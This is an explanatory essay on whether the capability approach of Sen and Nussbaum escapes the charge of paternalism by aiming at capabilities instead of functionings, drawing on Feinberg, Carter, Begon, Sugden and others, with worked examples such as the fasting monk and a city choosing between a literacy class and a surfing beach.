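# Does aiming at capabilities rather than functionings keep the capability approach from being paternalist?

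## What capabilities, functionings and paternalism are

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going, and how just their society is, by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in a few papers in the 1970s. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have developed it since, and the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Reports* brought a version of it into policy debate.

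Sen was unhappy with the two measures that dominated economics and political philosophy at the time, people's satisfaction and their resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells a case from his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?". Two people have the same resources, but one of them has a disability. She can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has to spend a good part of her money on the wheelchair. A count of resources leaves out both facts. A count of satisfaction may do worse, because if she is easy to please and the other person is not, equalizing satisfaction would mean giving more money to the other person.

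Sen and Nussbaum hold that public action should secure what people are able to do and be, and let them choose whether to do it. This is their answer to the charge of paternalism, which is roughly that a state with a theory of what is good for people will end up making them live by it. Whether the answer works depends a good deal on what "capability", "functioning" and "paternalism" mean.

### Functionings and capabilities

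In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Ingrid Robeyns gives the example of her sister going on a trip and inviting her along. Robeyns stays at home because she wants to do something else. Her sister has the functioning of going on a trip, while Robeyns has the capability but not the functioning. If a neighbour also stayed at home, but because she could not pay the fare, a survey of who travelled would record the same result for her and Robeyns, even though only the neighbour lacked the opportunity to go.

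A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting, reading, raising children, being well nourished or being ill. It need not take effort. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning.

A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has the right to vote and whom nobody would stop, but who has no way of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the capability. A woman who lives close to a polling station also lacks the capability if her country bars women from voting or if she risks violence by turning up.

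On the usual definition of capability, a person either has an option or does not, which Robeyns finds too blunt. A man and a woman who are equally talented may both be able to succeed in a profession, even though bias makes success much less likely for the woman. Robeyns proposes calling her opportunity less robust and expressing the difference as the probability that someone who tries will succeed.

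It also matters which functionings a person can achieve together. Her capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, and she chooses one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She can take a job with long hours and a long commute to feed her family, or stay at home and give her children the care they need. Each functioning is open to her separately, but her capability set doesn't include the combination she wants, which is having a job while her children are properly cared for. A government that assessed her opportunities one at a time would miss this and conclude that she was doing fine.

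In the capability approach, goods matter only for what people can do with them. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, a lecture on the measurement of poverty, illustrates this with a bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. The transport gives its owner the capability to move about in a way she could not manage without it, and moving about may give her pleasure, which economists call utility. Sen locates the standard of living at the capability. Owning a bicycle is a poor measure of it because an owner with a disability may be unable to ride. Pleasure is also a poor measure because it depends on temperament. A grumbling rich man may be less happy than a contented peasant and still have the higher standard of living.

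How much mobility a person gets from a bicycle depends on what capability theorists call conversion factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these by source into personal, social and environmental factors. Personal factors include the rider's physical condition and whether anyone taught her to cycle. Social factors include laws and customs, such as whether her neighbours tolerate women cycling. Environmental factors include the state of the roads. So if a ministry gives every household a bicycle, few of the new owners may be able to use it to get around.

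### Sen's usage and Nussbaum's

Sen and Nussbaum use the word "capability" differently. In Sen's earlier writings, each person has one capability, the whole set of combinations of functionings open to her. Nussbaum calls each separate opportunity a capability, so one person has many. Robeyns reports that the plural usage has prevailed, except among specialists in social choice theory and formal welfare economics, and that Sen came to use the word both ways, "perhaps reluctantly".

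Nussbaum also divides capabilities according to how much of the opportunity is already in place. *Basic* capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible, such as a newborn's capacity for language, which develops only if somebody talks to the child. *Internal* capabilities are developed traits and skills. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who can sew, has learned political skills and has become more self-confident. *Combined* capabilities are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions that let the person use them. When Nussbaum speaks of capabilities without an adjective, she means combined capabilities.

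Robeyns explains the difference between internal and combined capability with the example of a walk. A woman may have the skill and physical condition for walking, which gives her the internal capability. She may still lack the combined capability, because the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative or because there is a hurricane outside. Nussbaum observes that many societies educate people well enough to speak on politics but then repress political speech. People can also live where anyone may criticise the government without ever having learned to think critically or speak in public. Nussbaum grants that the line between internal and combined capability is not sharp, because people typically acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning and may lose it when they have no chance to function.

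Robeyns finds the distinctions useful but thinks the terms are poorly chosen. She would call an internal capability a skill or a character trait, because it is not yet an opportunity to do anything. Sen had already used "basic capability" to mean something else, the ability to reach some minimum level in the things that matter most, such as nourishment. He uses it to identify who counts as poor, and his sense is the more common one in the literature.

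Sen mainly wants a better way of comparing how well people live, and has declined to fix a list of the capabilities that count. Nussbaum wants principles of basic justice that could be written into a constitution, so she needs a list. Hers has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In her view, a just society brings every citizen above a threshold of combined capability in each of the ten, by which she does not mean "coerced functioning".

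### Paternalism

Parents tell their children what to eat and when to sleep on the ground that they know best. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg described the corresponding principle for states, which justifies coercion to protect people from harming themselves or, in an extreme version, to guide them toward their own good whether they like it or not.

This report defines paternalism narrowly, as interfering with a person's liberty to prevent her from harming herself. Rutger Claassen, a political philosopher who has asked how far capability theories are paternalist, works with three elements: interference with liberty, harm to self, and the voluntariness of the choice. A law against drunk driving interferes with liberty, but it is not paternalist to the extent that it protects other people on the road. A leaflet about the risks of smoking aims to prevent harm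 to self, but it is not paternalist either, because it takes no option away from the smoker. Some definitions are wider, such as Gerald Dworkin's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His covers any interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, by someone who acts only because he believes it will improve her welfare.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether a person's voluntary choices may be overridden for his own good. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example, taken from John Stuart Mill, of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. Nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has no further reason to hold him, but a hard paternalist may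 go on holding him for his own good. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's description of hard paternalism as protecting competent adults from the consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices".

Few choices are fully voluntary, and Feinberg does not require them to be. As Arneson explains the account, a choice is less voluntary if the person makes it under duress, in ignorance of a relevant fact, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, through faulty reasoning or without much care. It must be voluntary *enough* to be protected from interference, and the threshold rises with the size of the harm and how hard the harm would be to undo. By that standard, a hasty choice to lose a limb is open to interference, while a hasty choice of lunch is not. Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line. Jason Hanna's chapter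 *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) critically assesses Feinberg's version and then considers several others.

Suppose some young adults take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. Arneson points out that, on Feinberg's account, the later regret gives a soft paternalist no reason to step in, because what counts is the quality of the choice now. The same must hold for later gratitude. If a government compels a competent adult to exercise against her voluntary choice, on the grounds that she will be glad of her health at seventy, it is practising hard paternalism even if she does turn out to be glad. Children are a different case, because the definition of hard paternalism covers only competent adults. Nussbaum herself accepts compulsory schooling as a preparation for adult capability.

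Showing that a policy is paternalist does not show that it is wrong. Feinberg thought that a person's sufficiently voluntary choice to risk harm to herself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, though he accepted that the same concern could shape a tax on cigarettes. Arneson rejects even this limited ban on paternalism. He argues that a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important decision in life are both paternalist, but frustrate a person's interest in running her own life to very different degrees. He thinks it is fanatical to prohibit paternalism absolutely when the interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous. A defender of the capability approach can therefore either deny that her policies are paternalist or admit it and say that the paternalism is worth it. Sen and Nussbaum make the more ambitious claim that their policies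 are not paternalist.

### Perfectionism

A different complaint, that a view is perfectionist, is often also called paternalism. Perfectionism has several meanings in philosophy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) finds that they share an objective account of the good, which then informs ethics or politics. In politics, according to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022), a perfectionist thinks it permissible, or even obligatory, for a state to encourage worthwhile ways of living and discourage worthless or bad ones.

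Perfectionism concerns a state's reasons for acting, while paternalism concerns both what the state does to a person and why. The theocracy is both perfectionist and paternalist, but a state can act in one way without the other. A government that pays for an opera house because it believes opera makes for a finer life is perfectionist but not paternalist, since nobody has to attend. A seat-belt law is paternalist, but it rests on hardly any view of the good life beyond the thought that people are better off uninjured.

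A critic of the capability approach may be making either of two objections. The objection from perfectionism is that a state which adopts the approach favours some views of the good life over others, even if it never makes anybody live by them. The objection from paternalism is that the state will make people function in the approved ways.

Laughter shows the difference between functionings and capabilities. Nussbaum's list includes being able to laugh, under the heading of play. Claassen contrasts a government that requires people to laugh with one that requires that they be able to laugh. Requiring actual laughter would be grotesque. Requiring that people be able to laugh means something ordinary in practice, such as relief for women who work a full day at a job and then do all the housework and care at home. Nussbaum has this burden in mind when she defends putting play on the list. Women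 who gain free time this way don't have to spend it laughing.

She might still object. Suppose she belongs to a strict religious community that regards laughter and games as a waste of a life. No official has made her laugh, so on the face of it she has no complaint of paternalism. But her government has decided that play belongs to a life worthy of human dignity, and it spends her taxes accordingly. It has made no such decision about whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, Nussbaum's own example of an ability too unimportant to deserve protection. The government is therefore using a ranking of abilities that is not her own.

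Does aiming only at capabilities, as Sen and Nussbaum say they do, remove the objection from paternalism, the objection from perfectionism, both or neither?

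## The case that aiming at capabilities leaves the choice to the person

In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) calls it the "standard move" to answer the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should promote only capabilities. A government that took this advice would build a clinic in every district and let people decide whether to visit it. This move matters because, on his account, a capability theory is paternalist to the extent that it requires the government to promote particular functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities.

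### Nussbaum's statements from 1990 to 2011

In *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990), Nussbaum argues that political institutions should develop citizens' capabilities and ensure that every citizen has the circumstances she needs to use them. The aim is for people to have the ability, training and resources to function well, while the "choice itself is left to them."

Ten years later, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum restricted the claim to adults. A person with plenty of food may still fast, and a person with opportunities for play may still prefer to work all the time. Her reasons were also changing by then. The 1990 essay draws on Aristotle, who thought a good lawgiver should consider how people can share in the flourishing life open to them. In the lectures that led up to *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she treats the approach as a political doctrine about basic entitlements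 that citizens can accept without accepting a complete moral outlook, as she explains in *Beyond the Social Contract*. She still aims at capability, partly because citizens disagree so deeply about how to live.

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum treats the focus on choice as common to all capability theorists. She sees "a huge moral difference" between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes health capabilities, because only the second honours people's choices about how to live.

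Robeyns disagrees that the focus on choice is common ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks only two of the principles on Nussbaum's list are essential to every capability theory: treating each person as an end and accepting that there are many kinds of value. If she is right, someone could adopt the vocabulary of capabilities and functionings and still tell governments to aim at functionings. Sen and Nussbaum therefore need arguments for aiming at capabilities.

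### Why leave the choice to the person?

Suppose a government makes a man exercise for an hour a day. He may well become healthier, but officials have decided for him how much his health matters compared with an hour with his children. Nussbaum objects to this kind of policy out of respect for people's "powers of self-definition". She closely links human dignity to active striving, so she wants policies that support people's agency rather than treat them as passive recipients of benefit.

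Respect in this sense requires more than leaving people alone. Nussbaum cites the court cases that opened American public schools to children with severe cognitive disabilities. Many of these children might have been satisfied without an education, but the courts appealed to their dignity, which required developing their mental abilities. Respect for agency is therefore a reason both to provide the capability and to let the adult decide what to do with it.

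The argument applies only to people with enough agency to make their own choices. Robeyns notes that all capability theorists would promote functionings for infants and for people with advanced dementia. She also cites extensive psychological evidence that ordinary adults make systematic mistakes and often unintentionally harm their own interests. A capability theorist can consistently conclude either that the state should protect adults from these mistakes or that it should allow them. Someone who takes this evidence seriously may want to give choice less weight than Nussbaum does.

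Her appeal to different ways of life doesn't depend on people choosing well. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she gives the example of the Amish in the United States, who believe it would be wrong to take part in politics. They can endorse every citizen's right to vote, but would feel deeply violated by compulsory voting. Aiming at the capability therefore lets people with incompatible religious and secular views support the same constitution. This is a strong reason against requiring functionings that some people's convictions forbid, but a weaker one against requiring those that hardly anyone's convictions forbid, such as getting enough vitamin C.

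Another argument appeals to personal responsibility. Suppose two adults who cannot read have a real opportunity to attend a free evening class. One goes and learns to read, and the other stays at home because he prefers to watch football. If justice requires equal opportunity, the second man has no complaint against his society. Robeyns explains that anyone who holds people responsible for such choices should favour equality of capability over equality of functioning. She adds that philosophers disagree about how much weight responsibility deserves, and that in practice it is often impossible to find out why someone ended up badly off. The second man, for example, may have stayed at home because he was ashamed, not because he preferred football.

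Even where the facts are clear, responsibility does less than respect or pluralism to answer the charge of paternalism, because it explains why society might owe the man nothing further but doesn't explain why society may not make him attend.

Sen adds that choosing is itself part of living well. Two women might each marry the man she would have picked, though only one of them gets to choose. Sen thinks that the woman who chose has something the other lacks. Economists have traditionally valued a set of options by the best use a person can make of it, which would make the two women's situations equally good. Nussbaum agrees with Sen, because she values freedom for its own sake.

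If choosing is part of well-being, even a planner who cares only about people's well-being has a reason not to compel someone to do what is good for her, because doing so destroys some of what he wants to promote. But he may reply that choice is one good among several, and that a large enough gain in health could make up for its loss. To rule that out, Sen and Nussbaum have to appeal to respect for the person or explain why choice matters more than other goods.

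### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known example of why options should count compares a fasting person with a starving one. Suppose a monk who is fasting and a famine victim each eat 600 calories a day. They have the same nutritional functioning. But the monk could eat a proper meal, so his capability set includes being well nourished as well as going hungry, while the famine victim's includes only going hungry.

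A relief agency that looked only at food intake would have the same reason to send grain to the fasting monk as to the starving villagers. If the monk left his portion uneaten, the agency would have to count its work there as a failure and might consider how to make him eat. An agency that looked at capabilities would send the grain to the villagers, who lacked the option of eating enough, and would leave the monk alone because he already had that option.

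This shows that information about achievements is not enough, without showing that achievements are unimportant. The philosopher David Crocker explains in *Functioning and Capability* that Sen regards valuable functionings as intrinsically good. Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be pointless if people slept through their lives and never used them. The example supports evaluating options alongside achievements. The claim that governments should *aim* only at options depends on the arguments about respect, pluralism, responsibility and the value of choosing.

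Sen also found a way to express the difference in the language of functionings. A *refined functioning* is a functioning described together with the alternatives the person had. Robeyns quotes his remark that fasting is "choosing to starve when one does have other options". One can write a refined functioning as a pair, with what the person does first and the set she chose from second:

- Fasting: (going hungry, {going hungry, being nourished})
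- Starving: (going hungry, {going hungry})
- Eating by choice: (being nourished, {going hungry, being nourished})
- Being force-fed: (being nourished, {being nourished})

The refined description distinguishes fasting from starving, and a dinner guest from a prisoner with a feeding tube. The unrefined description can't, because it keeps only the first item in each pair. The refined description also shows why a government can't force people to eat by choice, since compulsion takes away the alternative. The economist Marc Fleurbaey later used the idea to argue for a focus on achievements.

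Sen does not aim to maximize the number of options people have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of eradicating malaria from a region. The residents lose the option of living in a malarial area, but Sen says their capability has grown because the lives open to them are better. Nobody had reason to want the lost option, whereas the monk has reason to want to fast. So whether an intervention reduces capability depends on the value of the options it removes, and somebody has to judge that value.

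Aiming at capabilities is also difficult in practice, because an official can observe whether people vote or eat but usually can't observe whether they could have done otherwise. Nussbaum infers from the high turnout in Gujarat that the state has done well in extending political capabilities, but she warns that a person may be fully capable of voting and choose not to. The inference is easy in some cases, such as assault, where nobody needs to ask whether the victim preferred it. In others, differences in achievement could reflect either opportunities or tastes. For comparisons between groups, Robeyns reports the proposal to treat a gap in functionings as a gap in capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why the groups would choose differently.

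A government that takes this advice will spend much of its time measuring functionings, even though it aims at capabilities. Using voter turnout as evidence of whether people are able to vote is not paternalist. But an official whose promotion depends on turnout has a motive to press people to vote, even if the government's aim is only to make them able to.

### Why Sen is less exposed than Nussbaum

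Sen separates a person's well-being, which is how well her own life is going, from her agency. Her agency concerns all the goals she has reason to pursue, including goals that do nothing for her own life or make it worse. For both well-being and agency, he also distinguishes what she achieves from her freedom to achieve it.

A prisoner who goes on hunger strike to get other prisoners released has low and falling well-being, but if they go free, she has achieved something she cares about far more than her own comfort. Her jailers may have excellent evidence that eating would be better for her, but it doesn't follow that she is making a mistake. Sen can therefore give an account of what makes a person's life go well for her without telling her to put her own well-being first. A paternalist needs more than such an account, because he interferes for a person's own good even when she has decided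 that something else matters more.

The distinction doesn't make it wrong for the jailers to feed her. To show that it is wrong, Sen would have to add that an adult's decisions about her own life take priority over her well-being. But the distinction does remove one easy route to paternalism, which is to identify what is good for a person and assume she must want it above everything else.

According to Robeyns, Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities because he considers agency and the process of choice important. When a government uses the approach for a particular policy, he thinks the people affected should decide which capabilities count as valuable. Philosophers may offer them arguments, but theory alone can't settle the matter. As Robeyns reads him, Sen objects to using one list for every purpose, but not to selecting capabilities for a given purpose, and he takes seriously who makes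 the selection and by what procedure.

One might worry that people will never agree. Sen's reply is that they can often agree on what to do without agreeing on exactly how much each capability matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people who value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. They have to choose between two programmes:

- Programme A provides one unit of literacy and two of health. Its value is 2.5 to the person who cares most about literacy and 2.2 to the person who cares least.
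- Programme B provides two units of literacy and one of health. Its value is 2 to the first person and 1.4 to the last.

All four prefer Programme A, so a public decision in favour of it doesn't require anyone to give up her own weighting.

This makes Sen's position less open to the charge of paternalism than Nussbaum's. Take again the member of a strict religious community who thinks that play is a waste of a life. Under a constitution modelled on Nussbaum's list, play has special protection because a philosopher argued that human dignity requires it. Under Sen's procedure, the believer can argue against spending public money on play and vote accordingly. She may still lose, and a majority can be as overbearing as a philosopher, but she has had a part in the decision.

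Sen's approach offers less as a result. Nussbaum thinks it reasonable for him to avoid a list when he is only comparing how well people live, but doubts that it is wise when he turns to justice. Anyone who wants to use capabilities in law has to say that some are important, others trivial and a few bad, such as the capacity for cruelty. By itself, Sen's approach doesn't guarantee a girl in Gujarat any particular capability if the people around her decide that she doesn't need it.

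### Nussbaum's partial defence of paternalism

Nussbaum doesn't claim to avoid paternalism in every sense. In *Women and Human Development* she considers the complaint that universal standards treat people like children who don't know what is good for them. She replies that the critic already accepts at least one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. This is a good reply to someone who rejects all universal standards, but it doesn't show that the critic must also accept play or relations with other species, which are on her list too.

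She then argues that any bill of rights is paternalist toward families and groups that treat some of their members as inferior. The Indian constitution, for example, forbids discrimination on grounds of caste or sex, even where tradition recommends it. She thinks people dislike paternalism because they value liberty of choice in fundamental matters, so they can consistently support the kinds of paternalism that protect that liberty.

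On the narrow definition of paternalism, Nussbaum concedes more than she needs to. A law that forbids an employer to turn away applicants because of their caste takes some of his liberty in order to protect the applicants, just as a drunk-driving law restricts drivers in order to protect other people. So her example can't show that paternalism is sometimes acceptable.

Many of the preferences Nussbaum wants governments to disregard are about how other people live. She says that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and notes that her list includes many functions that people over the ages have preferred not to grant to women. A man's preference that his wife should not own property is about how she lives, so overriding it is no more paternalist than stopping him from taking her wages.

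A woman might share his opinion because people who have lived with deprivation for a long time may stop wanting what they never expect to get. Capability theorists call this an *adaptive preference*. A government that aims at capabilities gives her a right to own property and access to a bank, and she may leave both unused. She has lost no option, so on the narrow definition she has no complaint of paternalism.

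Nussbaum says only that aiming at capability avoids paternalism to some extent, because her notion of choice is itself normative. On her list, practical reason includes reflecting critically on how to plan one's life. If the woman grew up without the chance to consider a different life, she lacks an important capability even if she is content, and a government following Nussbaum's approach has a reason to act. Offering her an education would still leave the decision to her.

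Slavery by voluntary contract is a harder case. Nussbaum expects virtually all capability theorists to prohibit it. Suppose a competent adult with no dependants wants to sell himself, knows what he is doing and isn't under pressure. If the state stops him for his own sake, it is practising hard paternalism, even though it has removed one option to protect the rest and hasn't required him to function in any particular way. A government that aimed only at capabilities could therefore still be paternalist, because it might restrict what people do now to preserve what they are able to do later. Nussbaum can argue that the prohibition is worth the interference, but that is different from denying that it is paternalist.

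### What the position has to show

The capability approach does not justify a government forcing people to be free. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, warned that rulers could coerce people in the name of a "true self" that supposedly wanted what the rulers wanted. Robeyns explains that capabilities are a different kind of freedom. A capability is a person's access to valuable options, and this idea involves no claim about which self should choose.

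Sen goes further and counts coercion as a loss of freedom in his own sense. He understands freedom as what a person is able to do, given both outside restraints and her own limitations. If someone interferes with her, she can do less, so her freedom in this sense shrinks too, "unless compensated by some other factor".

If the government makes an adult practise her reading every week, it takes away some of her freedom now. But if she would otherwise forget how to read, it may also preserve a much larger freedom for later. On Sen's accounting, the compulsion could leave her with more capability overall.

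A government can secure the opportunity to vote without making anyone use it. If there is a polling station nearby and nobody threatens her, a woman who hasn't voted in thirty years can still vote in the next election. Aiming at capabilities leaves the choice to the person in general only if the other capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum care about are like this too, so that people can acquire and keep them without anyone requiring them to function.

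## The objection that choosing which capabilities count already overrides people

A government that secures the opportunity to vote, but doesn't make anyone vote, has still decided that this opportunity is worth securing, and it hasn't decided the same about most other things its citizens might like to be able to do. The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks such a judgement leaves some paternalism in the capability approach even if nobody has to use the capabilities it secures.

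### Carter's argument

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, examines three accounts of how the value of capabilities relates to the value of functionings. He thinks the accounts are paternalist to different degrees and that capability theorists drift between them. Jessica Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, quotes the least paternalist of the three, which Carter offers as a possible reading of Nussbaum. On this reading, the government wants people to have specific capabilities but doesn't mind whether they use them. But to choose those capabilities, the theorist has to consult a list of functionings that she has drawn up independently. For example, she decides that being able to play deserves protection and being able to whistle while standing on one's head doesn't, based on what she thinks about playing and whistling.

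Carter traces the drifting between capabilities and functionings to two worries. Anti-paternalism is a reason to emphasise capabilities, since people should decide for themselves what to do. Anti-fetishism is a reason to emphasise functionings, since fetishism here means treating a means as if it were the thing that matters. In "Equality of What?", Sen had brought this charge against John Rawls, who compared people's positions by their share of goods such as income. Sen argued that goods matter for what they do for people. A critic can make the same objection to capabilities. If what is good is being nourished, why should a government be content once it has made nourishment possible?

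A capability theorist who says that being able to read matters because reading enriches a life has to explain why she is satisfied with a town full of people who could read but never do. She could say instead that people should have the choice, but then she has to explain why this choice matters so much more than the choice to whistle upside down. The natural explanation is that reading enriches a life, which was her first answer and raises the same problem about the town.

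Carter proposes a fourth account, which gives weight to the *content-independent* or *non-specific* value of freedom. Pietro Intropi, in *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, explains this as the idea that it is valuable to have freedom as such, and not only to have certain valuable options. If that is right, a theorist can value a capability without first approving of the functioning. Nor does she fetishize the capability, because she no longer regards the freedom as a mere means. Carter claims that only this account would remove all traces of paternalism. He adds that capability theorists may have reasons to reject it, but that those reasons do not come from the capability approach itself. The basic idea that people should be able to do and be things does not rank those things.

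The economist Robert Sugden argues that people have reason to want even options they don't care about now, because more opportunity lets them satisfy whatever preferences they might turn out to have. A woman of twenty-five may have no interest in living abroad, but if she keeps the opportunity, she can go at forty should she want to. An official who closed it off because she had shown no interest would be guessing what she will want later. Intropi also defends the non-specific value of freedom by appeal to the limits of what we know.

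### A literacy class or a surfing beach

Suppose a city has enough money for one new project. It can open an evening reading class or clear a stretch of rocky shore for surfing. One resident, a retired docker, never learned to read and doesn't want to, but he would love to surf. Which project would do more for his capabilities?

An official who wants to count the docker's options has to decide what one option is. If being able to read is one and being able to surf is another, the reading class and the surfing project tie. If she counts reading a newspaper, a tenancy agreement, a medicine label and a letter from his grandson separately, the class is ahead by four to one. A colleague who prefers the beach can then divide surfing by the time of day, the kind of board and the size of the wave. Both count correctly by their own descriptions, so they need a further rule for choosing between those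 descriptions. A man who can read a timetable or fill in a form can go on to do many other things, which gives the class a solid advantage, but it has that advantage whether or not the docker wants to do any of them.

Another official ranks the projects by what people have reason to value, a phrase that is central to Sen's approach and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain which opportunities the approach is concerned with. She will almost certainly choose the class, because reading helps people follow politics and spot a dishonest contract, and it's hard to say anything as weighty for surfing. If the docker tells her that he doesn't care, she might reply that he will. As Begon notes, Nussbaum assumes that people come to value functionings such as literacy once they have experienced them. That may well be true of him, but he can find out only by attending a class he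 doesn't want to attend.

If the city goes by the docker's own ranking, it will choose the beach, and the class will count for nothing because he will never attend it. Begon makes a similar objection to Nussbaum. She argues that people who don't value the functionings on Nussbaum's list may be entitled to opportunities they can't really exercise, but not to the ones that would let them live as they think best. She proposes redefining capabilities as control over areas of life.

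The count can therefore differ from the docker's ranking. If reading opens up more options than surfing does, someone who values freedom whatever its content may have to tell the docker that the class would make him freer, even though he wants only the beach. Carter's account avoids judging functionings, but it doesn't guarantee that people get what they ask for.

There are good reasons not to promise that. The docker may have stopped wanting to read when he was eight because a teacher told him he was too stupid to learn, in which case his ranking reflects that injury as much as his taste. Residents also disagree with each other. If 300 people want the beach and 80 want the class, a city that follows the majority will disappoint the 80. Any method of choosing will leave somebody without what they wanted, so the docker needs a better complaint than that he didn't get his choice.

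Begon counts Carter among the critics who respond to this objection by giving up capabilities for resources. If the city gave each resident an equal share of the budget, one could pay a tutor and another could buy a surfboard, and no official would have to compare reading with surfing. But a surfboard is no use without a beach, and one person's share won't clear a shoreline. Equal shares also bring back the problem that led Sen to capabilities, since a man with severe dyslexia needs far more tuition than his neighbour to become equally able to read.

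### The extra brand of washing powder

In his comments on Sen's lectures *The Standard of Living* (1987), the philosopher Bernard Williams raised a difficulty for counting capabilities. When a manufacturer brings out yet another brand of washing powder, shoppers gain the capability to choose that brand, but it is hard to believe that their lives have improved in any way that a theory of the standard of living should record.

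Counting combinations makes the difficulty worse. A supermarket that sells 40 washing powders and 30 fabric softeners offers 1,200 combinations, and a forty-first powder adds 30 more. An official who counted this way and treated literacy as a single option would have to conclude that the new powder had done thirty times as much for the docker as learning to read would.

The obvious repair is to give little weight to an option that closely resembles one people already have, but this brings back the judgement about what matters that counting was supposed to make unnecessary. How closely two options resemble each other depends on what one is interested in. Marking a cross beside one candidate's name is almost the same physical act as marking it two centimetres lower, beside her opponent's, yet voters treat these as very different options because they care who governs. Shoppers treat two washing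 powders as nearly the same option because they care about clean clothes and not about the recipe.

Sen agreed that some functionings are trivial. He held that nobody can evaluate capabilities without deciding which functionings are important, so he took the washing powder example as a reason to rank them.

A defender of content-independent value can still say that freedom as such has some value and that certain freedoms have a great deal more, so that literacy easily outranks the powder. But the extra value of literacy comes from a judgement about functionings. Whatever Carter found objectionable in that judgement therefore still applies, and the more extra value the defender gives to literacy, the more strongly it applies.

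She might do better to build on Sugden's point about the preferences people might turn out to have, and give an option more weight the more likely it is that someone would come to care about it. Hardly anyone will ever have strong feelings about a forty-first powder, but plenty of people take up surfing, including people whose neighbours think it a waste of time. An official would need to know something about human tastes but wouldn't need a theory of which tastes are worthy. She would still have to decide how far-fetched a preference can be before she ignores it, which imposes her judgment on people, though less than ranking ways of life would.

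### Who decides what people have reason to value?

Economists often treat a person's choices as evidence of her preferences, and take those preferences as given. Aleksander Ostapiuk (2024), in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach*, explains that Sen objects to this because very deprived people may be content with little, and because people often choose for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Sen therefore wants preferences to withstand reasoned scrutiny. Ostapiuk observes that an economist who stops assuming people choose what is best for them has to say what would be best, which exposes her to the charge of paternalism.

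Ostapiuk finds two kinds of scrutiny in Sen. One uses people's rankings of their own preferences, as when a smoker prefers to smoke but wishes he didn't. The other is public reasoning, in which people test their preferences in discussion with others. If the docker is ashamed that he can't read and wishes he had the courage to try, the official who funds the class is acting on the docker's own judgement. But if he has thought about it and still prefers the waves, she can only appeal to what other people have concluded.

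Sugden criticised Sen in 2006 by comparing him with John Stuart Mill. Sen and Mill both think that freedom is part of a good life, and both recognise that people's desires can adapt to bad circumstances. But Mill ties a person's well-being to her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are, whereas Sen ties it to her freedom to choose what she has *reason* to desire, and wants democratic politics to reach a collective judgement about that. Sugden asks why anyone should need a reason. He fears that if society or its theorists judge what is best for people, they may use that judgement to restrict people's liberty, and he cites Nussbaum's work as evidence that the danger is real.

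Mozaffar Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that the criticism succeeds only against a narrow reading of Sen and has less force against a broad one. Sen himself criticises the approach, read narrowly, for leaving too little room for liberty. Qizilbash also argues that Nussbaum follows Mill in leaving people free to act on any desires that don't harm others, which partly answers Sugden's criticism of her. He grants that Sen and Nussbaum both recognise the danger of illiberal restrictions when governments apply their ideas.

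This is a fair defence of Sen, but it relies on his concern for liberty. The phrase "reason to value" does not itself protect the docker. If other people may settle what he has reason to value, he is safe only because Sen has a further reason not to let them act on their conclusion by force.

### Can a capability policy be neutral?

Séverine Deneulin, who works within the capability approach, argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (2002) that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. Deneulin thinks its followers should stop hoping for neutrality between ways of life. An education ministry, for example, has to divide a limited number of school hours between music, accounting, sport and religious instruction. It can't give children every capability, and to choose sensibly it needs some idea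 of what an education is for.

Sen seems better able than Nussbaum to answer this objection, because he leaves the selection to public discussion. Tulsa Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that he can't. Sen treats reflective discussion as valuable from the start, and people did not reach that view through discussion. He must then also value the capabilities people need to take part. This puts him at odds with anyone who would settle how to live by tradition, authority or religion. A woman who believes that scripture has already settled the matter may speak and vote at the public meeting, but the others will treat scripture as one more opinion to scrutinise, and she doesn't accept that it is.

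Nussbaum answers that citizens need to accept her list only for political purposes. But Begon thinks the approach remains perfectionist as long as the list represents opportunities for functionings essential to a good life, whatever citizens' reasons for accepting it.

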